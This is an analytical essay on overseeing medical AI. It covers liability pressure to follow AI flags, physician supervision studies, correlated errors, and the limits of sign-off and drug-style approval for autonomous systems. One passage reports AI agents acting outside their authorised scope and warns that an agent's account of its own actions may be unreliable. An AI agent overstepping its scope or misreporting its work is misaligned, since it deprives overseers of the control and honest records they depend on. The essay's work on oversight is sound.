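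The model by McLaughlin and Spiess shows how this could affect practice. Suppose an unnecessary follow-up scan does 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed does the patient 19. A radiologist who considers only the patient should order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 5%, or 1 / (1 + 19). Now suppose that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit and that losing it would harm her by the equivalent of 20 units. If the shares in the table are her chances of losing, then without AI she adds 0.563 × 20 to the harm of a miss, and her threshold falls to 3.2%. If the AI has flagged the scan, she adds 0.729 × 20, and the threshold falls to 2.9%.

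In this example, the AI's flag adds much less to the change in her behaviour than the fear of being sued does. The flag's effect could be larger in practice, because doctors may greatly overestimate their chance of losing a lawsuit. The legal pressure also favours following the flag, because a patient who has an unnecessary scan seldom has much reason to sue. A radiologist can therefore protect herself by following every flag, including those she believes are wrong.

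Neither experiment can predict verdicts very precisely. Participants read short descriptions and did not hear witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors. Most real disputes never reach a jury. Every case ended in harm, which made the physician's decision look worse than it may have looked at the time. Neither experiment tested a pre-selected order, so they don't show whether jurors would blame Dr R for leaving the ventilator settings alone or forgive him because the hospital had chosen them.

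A hospital can still reduce the pressure to comply. It can record the AI's false-alarm rate beside each flag, so that anyone reviewing an override knows how often flags are wrong. It can also state in its policies that it expects clinicians to override the system at times. When a patient is harmed, it can review accepted advice as carefully as rejected advice. If it questions only overrides, clinicians will soon learn to avoid overriding the system, however easy the software makes it.

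## Where clinical analogies to AI oversight fail

Proposals for overseeing AI often copy safeguards that medicine has long used to protect patients, such as senior physicians supervising trainees, colleagues giving second opinions, clinicians signing off decisions, and drugs passing trials before doctors can prescribe them. Each safeguard works only under certain conditions. Some of these conditions already fail for the advisory systems that hospitals use, while others fail only when a system is general (used for many kinds of task) or autonomous (acting without a person deciding each case).

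Medicine itself borrowed the idea of a "clinician in the loop" from engineering, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, the physician Lazarus (2026) objects to comparing medical AI with a plane that lands itself in fog. He argues that a landing has a fixed runway and predictable physics, while in medicine people may disagree about the goal.

### The senior physician and the trainee

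In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether it is time to license AI. They would license it much as American authorities license physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under supervision or in collaboration (Penn LDI, *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*). According to Medical Dialogues, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk tasks. Developers would be liable for lower-risk tasks that the system does with some autonomy.

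The analogy holds in that AI systems, like trainees, should gain responsibility in steps. CRICO, which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals, advises them to match supervision to the trainee's experience, the complexity of the problem and the harm a mistake could cause. In *The AI agent-augmented physician*, Grover sorts tasks for AI agents similarly. A physician could approve a repeat prescription for a stable patient at a glance, but should check every detail of an insulin change and keep the agent out of a conversation with a dying patient's family.

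Malpractice data suggest that supervision failures can be serious. In CRICO's analysis, 57% of cases alleging a failure to oversee trainees involved severe injury or death, compared with 45% of all cases. Trainees may have been treating sicker patients, so the difference doesn't show that poor supervision made the injuries worse. The data also leave out every case in which a supervisor caught the mistake, so they can't show how often supervision works.

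A supervisor is useful partly because she knows more than the trainee. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, put an AI system in the trainee's place. Their system, g-AMIE, interviewed patient actors by text in 60 scenarios, under instructions not to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. It then wrote a note with its proposed diagnoses and next steps, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician could read the whole conversation, edit the note and the message, and either approve the message or request a follow-up consultation. Two groups of clinicians, one of less experienced physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same job as g-AMIE under the same rules. The overseeing physicians did not know whether a note came from a clinician or the AI.

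The overseers' edits improved the less experienced physicians' diagnoses in 20% of scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in about 17%. They improved the AI's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios (7%) and made them worse in 13 (22%). The AI had less room for improvement. An automated rater judged its leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

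These results probably make supervision look worse than it is. Overseers often shortened the AI's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the independent physicians who rated the edits may have judged notes by different standards. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study likely underestimates them. All but one of the authors worked at Google, which developed the system.

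The overseers did consistently correct the AI when it got details of the conversation wrong, which happened about as often as it did with the clinicians. In one case, the AI missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Overseers could find such mistakes by comparing the note with the conversation. A supervisor can therefore help even when she is the weaker diagnostician, if she can check the facts herself, as the child welfare workers described earlier could.

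Future supervisors may know less, because trainees who hand their reasoning to AI may never learn to do it themselves. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) warn of this "never-skilling" in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed an LLM's wrong answers. Educators may also understand the tools less well than their students do. *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025), a notice about the review from UCSF, where one of its authors works, acknowledges that many learners will have more experience with AI.

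The review is about supervising a trainee who uses AI, which is easier than supervising the AI itself. An educator can ask the trainee how she reached her diagnosis, what she asked the AI, and which evidence counts against its answer. The educator can also have her present a case without AI to find out what she knows. Questioning works less well on a model, because it can give a fluent explanation that reveals little about how it reached its answer.

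Supervisors also rely on trainees to call when a case is beyond their ability, and CRICO tells hospitals to make clear that asking for help is a normal part of safe practice. Doctors do not always admit mistakes, but they have patients they care about and a licence to lose. A model has no career, so any penalty has to fall on a company. Penn LDI notes that one company may build a model, another adapt it, and others add plug-ins, so it may be unclear which to penalise. A regulator might also hesitate to suspend a model's licence, because every hospital using it would lose it, including those where it works well.

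Honest reporting matters more when nobody watches each step. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases of AI agents acting outside their authorised scope. An overseer can't rely on such an agent's account of its actions as she might rely on a clinical trainee's, so she needs a record that the agent cannot alter.

### The second opinion

Some clinicians compare AI to a colleague. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a white paper funded by the MPS Foundation, a patient-safety charity, reports on simulated consultations between British doctors and actors playing patients. In some consultations the doctor had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and in others whether to advise a caesarean section, usually with help from what looked like an AI tool. One doctor said that without the tool they would probably have phoned a diabetes colleague. Another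 compared it to having a more junior doctor in the room.

As with a colleague, a disagreement with an AI can prompt a physician to think again. But shared errors weaken this check, as they weaken the rule of disagreement described earlier. Suppose each adviser is wrong in a share p of cases, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both are always wrong together. Then:

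**chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)**

If two opinions are each wrong about 10% of patients and their errors are independent, both are wrong about 10 patients in 1,000. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong about 55. If it is 1, both are wrong about the same 100, so the second opinion reveals none of the first one's errors.

Human colleagues are not fully independent either. They learn from the same guidelines, and the second doctor often hears the first one's account before seeing the patient. An AI may make quite different mistakes from a doctor's. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others because it had learned features of that hospital's physical surroundings instead of signs of disease. A radiologist would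 be unlikely to make that mistake, so she and the algorithm could correct each other.

The problem is greater when one AI checks another. Two copies of the pneumonia algorithm would share its fault, so consulting both would not give a hospital an independent second opinion. Different models may also share mistakes if they learned from similar data. A general model makes this harder to notice, because the same model may summarise the patient's record, suggest the diagnosis and review the treatment plan. If the summary leaves out an allergy, the later steps may all repeat the omission and seem to confirm one another.

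A person's opinion can also depend on the AI's work. The g-AMIE overseers read interviews they had not conducted. The AI asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that the scenario writers considered important, compared with 40% for the less experienced physicians and 52% for the other group. Even a good clinician would not ask about them all, but the overseers could not read answers to questions nobody had asked, and some wanted an easier way to contact the patient.

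The analogy also assumes that a doctor feels free to disagree with a colleague. In a survey of 929 British doctors that Lawton and colleagues cite, 54% felt confident they would ignore an AI recommendation they disagreed with. Doctors in the simulations were often less comfortable disagreeing with the AI. One said that the tool "made me second guess myself quite a lot", and another felt guilty for perhaps not knowing enough, but still thought the tool was wrong. Lawton and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals tell clinicians not to treat AI as a senior colleague or feel obliged to defer to it.

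They also recommend that tools supply information rather than recommendations until Britain changes its product liability law. They argue that under the current law the clinician may become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for faults in software she could not control. This is a good reason to change the law, but a weaker reason to withhold recommendations. The case for withholding them rests mainly on what clinicians preferred and on who would be liable, and most physicians surveyed for the trauma study described earlier wanted recommendations. The white paper also attributes the remark about guilt to a consultation in which the tool made no recommendation, so withholding recommendations may not remove the pressure to agree.

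### The clinician's sign-off

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what an AI produces before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health. This leaves the decision to someone who can know the patient, stop a mistake before it does harm, and be held responsible by the patient. But the clinician needs time to review each case and the ability to recognise errors.

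Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that clinicians are poorly prepared for this job. Price, a law professor, told Michigan Law that many lack the time or training to check an AI's answers, and that people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. The trials of wrong advice described earlier generally support him, although clinicians in the antibiotic study could often recognise and ignore bad advice.

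He also objects that there may be no suitable clinician to ask. Suppose an AI can examine eyes in a town without an ophthalmologist. If an ophthalmologist has to check every result, the town is no better off. IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), an extract from an article in *JAMA*, similarly argues that the shortage of clinicians creates an urgent demand for AI that decides without a clinician reviewing each case.

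Physician review can quickly become a bottleneck. In the g-AMIE study, overseeing a case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review takes 12, so a physician can review five cases an hour. An AI that interviews 50 patients an hour would then need ten physicians to review its work. If the clinic has only one physician, her approval means much less because she has just 72 seconds per patient.

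Reviewing patients one at a time can also hide a pattern. Suppose a system misses a diagnosis in 10% of patients from one ethnic group and 5% of other patients. A clinician who sees 20 patients from that group should expect two misses instead of one. Even if she noticed both, she could reasonably put the difference down to chance. Someone has to compare results across many patients to detect the pattern, and signing off on individual cases doesn't do that. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in *The Lancet*, makes the related argument that oversight by a single, supposedly neutral reviewer fails to detect harm to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

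An autonomous agent's work may not even divide clearly into cases. An agent that manages a patient's heart failure might order a blood test, read the result, change a dose and book an appointment. A physician who approves every step saves little time, but if she approves only the final plan, she may miss a misread result that affected the later steps. Grover's three levels of supervision help only if she knows in advance which tasks are risky, and he acknowledges, based on his own work with coding agents, that people may not know this.

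According to The Regulatory Review, Price would give clinicians limited and clearly defined duties for now. In the longer term, he wants developers to test systems with minimal oversight from clinicians, and experts to check random samples of their work after release. This would be more honest than relying on a review that nobody has time to do. Random checks are good at finding common faults but not rare ones. Suppose a system handles 10,000 patients a month and makes a dangerous mistake with ten. If experts check 200 cases at random, they have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 2,600. It would therefore make sense to check more of the cases where a mistake could do the most harm.

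There is also too little evidence to drop sign-off in general. Physicians Practice (2026) discusses the claim that AI alone may outperform a care team, but cautions that most of the evidence comes from simulated exams instead of real patients. It also notes that nobody has settled how the practice, physician and vendor would share the blame if such a system misdiagnosed someone.

### The drug trial

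A manufacturer has to show that a new drug works and is acceptably safe before selling it. A similar rule for AI would require developers to produce evidence before the public bears the risk. It would also encourage randomised comparisons, which can correct first impressions that are too favourable. In Penda's clinics, for example, reviewers preferred the notes of clinicians who had AI Consult, but the randomised trial found no significant reduction in treatment failure.

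Regulatory approval remains useful only if a product keeps performing as it did when it was approved. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) observes that people treat most medical technologies as stable once a regulator has approved them, but that AI performance can vary greatly between places and over time. This happens even when nobody changes the software. When the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, systems that predicted sepsis became much less accurate because hospitals had very different patients. A small clinic may also lack the staff to follow up on recommendations that work well in a large hospital.

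Developers also change the software. In the United States, the maker of an AI device often gets permission for a new version by showing that it is substantially equivalent to the existing one. But after several such steps, the latest version may be quite different from the first. The drift can be large across products. Price cites a system for finding abnormalities in breast MRI scans that served as the comparison for one that looks for abnormalities in brain CT scans.

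The FDA is developing another route, in which a developer's original application describes future changes and how the developer will test them. For example, the plan for a system that assesses skin lesions might allow the developer to extend it to new phone cameras after testing, but not to sell it directly to patients. This is sensible for updates that developers can foresee, but less suited to an LLM, whose answers can change within one conversation because of what the user types or which documents the software retrieves.

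A general model also has no equivalent of a drug's indication, the condition a drug is approved to treat. A trial of an LLM for diagnosing pneumonia is weak evidence about its advice on cancer drugs, and even weaker evidence about its programming. The model may change faster than researchers can test it.

When a trial misses a problem, doctors and regulators rely on patients' outcomes to reveal it later. Price argues that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. The FDA's database collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, so it wasn't designed to measure how often a system is right. In a study he cites, 98% of the reports about AI devices between 2010 and 2023 concerned just five devices, and most described the problem only as a "malfunction". Manufacturers submit almost 97% of reports about medical devices in general. Nearly a third of reports arrive late, mostly by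 more than six months. That is a long delay for AI devices, since 43% of their recalls happen within a year of clearance.

Drugs can also cause harm that takes years to emerge, and Price concedes that other medical technologies are less stable than people assume. An autonomous system leaves less time to respond, because it can repeat a mistake with thousands of patients before the first patient's outcome is known. Grover adds that a doctor can't undo the effects of a wrong drug as easily as a programmer can undo a bad change to software.

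### Which assumptions already fail in medicine

Several assumptions behind these analogies are already doubtful for medical AI that advises on one kind of decision, and most of them are even weaker for general and autonomous systems.

| Assumption | Medical advisory systems | General or autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor knows more than the system | Already fails for some diagnoses, though she may have facts the system lacks | No one person is an expert in every task |
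| Errors are independent | Often fails, because hard cases confuse both the clinician and the system | One model may produce the work and also check it |
| Outcomes reveal mistakes in time | Often fails, because reports are late or missing | The system may repeat a mistake many times before anyone sees the result |
| The adviser can face sanctions and reports honestly | Penalties fall on people and companies, and reporting is patchy | An agent's own account may be the only record unless someone else keeps one |
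| Cases come one at a time | Mostly holds when a clinician sees each patient | Fails when an agent works faster than people can review |
| The approved product stays the same | Partly holds, because the software may be fixed while patients and working practices change | Instructions, documents and tools can change what the system does from one task to the next |

The clearest example of an assumption that can hold in ordinary medical use but fail for autonomous systems is that cases come one at a time. The other assumptions need attention in hospitals now, even if no one applies the analogies elsewhere.

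### What carries over

Medical research is still useful. The trials of wrong advice described earlier, for example, measured over-reliance directly. The rates they found may not apply to other work, because a physician who reads an X-ray and a programmer who checks an agent's code face different mistakes under different pressures. But the method is easy to reuse. Grover suggests training doctors with simulated agent failures that are subtle enough for a tired trainee to miss, and an organisation could test its reviewers the same way.

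Suppose an organization hides 50 known faults in a batch of an agent's work, and the reviewers find 30, or 60%. If they also find 12 real faults, the batch probably contained about 20, so they missed about eight. This estimate is reliable only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. It is also imprecise, because with 50 planted faults the reviewers' true success rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. It is still better evidence than a record that someone approved everything.

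Graded responsibility can be applied to AI with some changes. A trainee who handles difficult pneumonia cases well can usually be trusted with easier ones, and she keeps her skill when she moves to another hospital. The pneumonia algorithm lost its accuracy elsewhere, so an AI should be tested separately for each task and setting before it is trusted, and tested again after a major update. The limits on an AI's autonomy should also depend on whether a person can undo a mistake, which is usually easier to judge in advance than how likely the mistake is.

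Incident review may work even better for AI than for people. CRICO encourages hospitals to discuss near misses, where a mistake could have harmed a patient but did not, and to look for the causes of adverse events. When a trainee makes a mistake, the lesson may reach only the colleagues who hear about it. If a developer keeps a full record of its system's inputs and actions, it can investigate the failure, send a fix to every user, and then test whether the new version makes the same mistake.

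But the developer has to hear about the failure first. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a medical device, but they don't have to report malfunctions and gain little by doing so. Price adds that insurers rarely pay for the continuous monitoring that would reveal less obvious problems. A reporting scheme for general AI would face the same difficulty. It would probably need a legal duty to report near misses and someone to pay for finding them.
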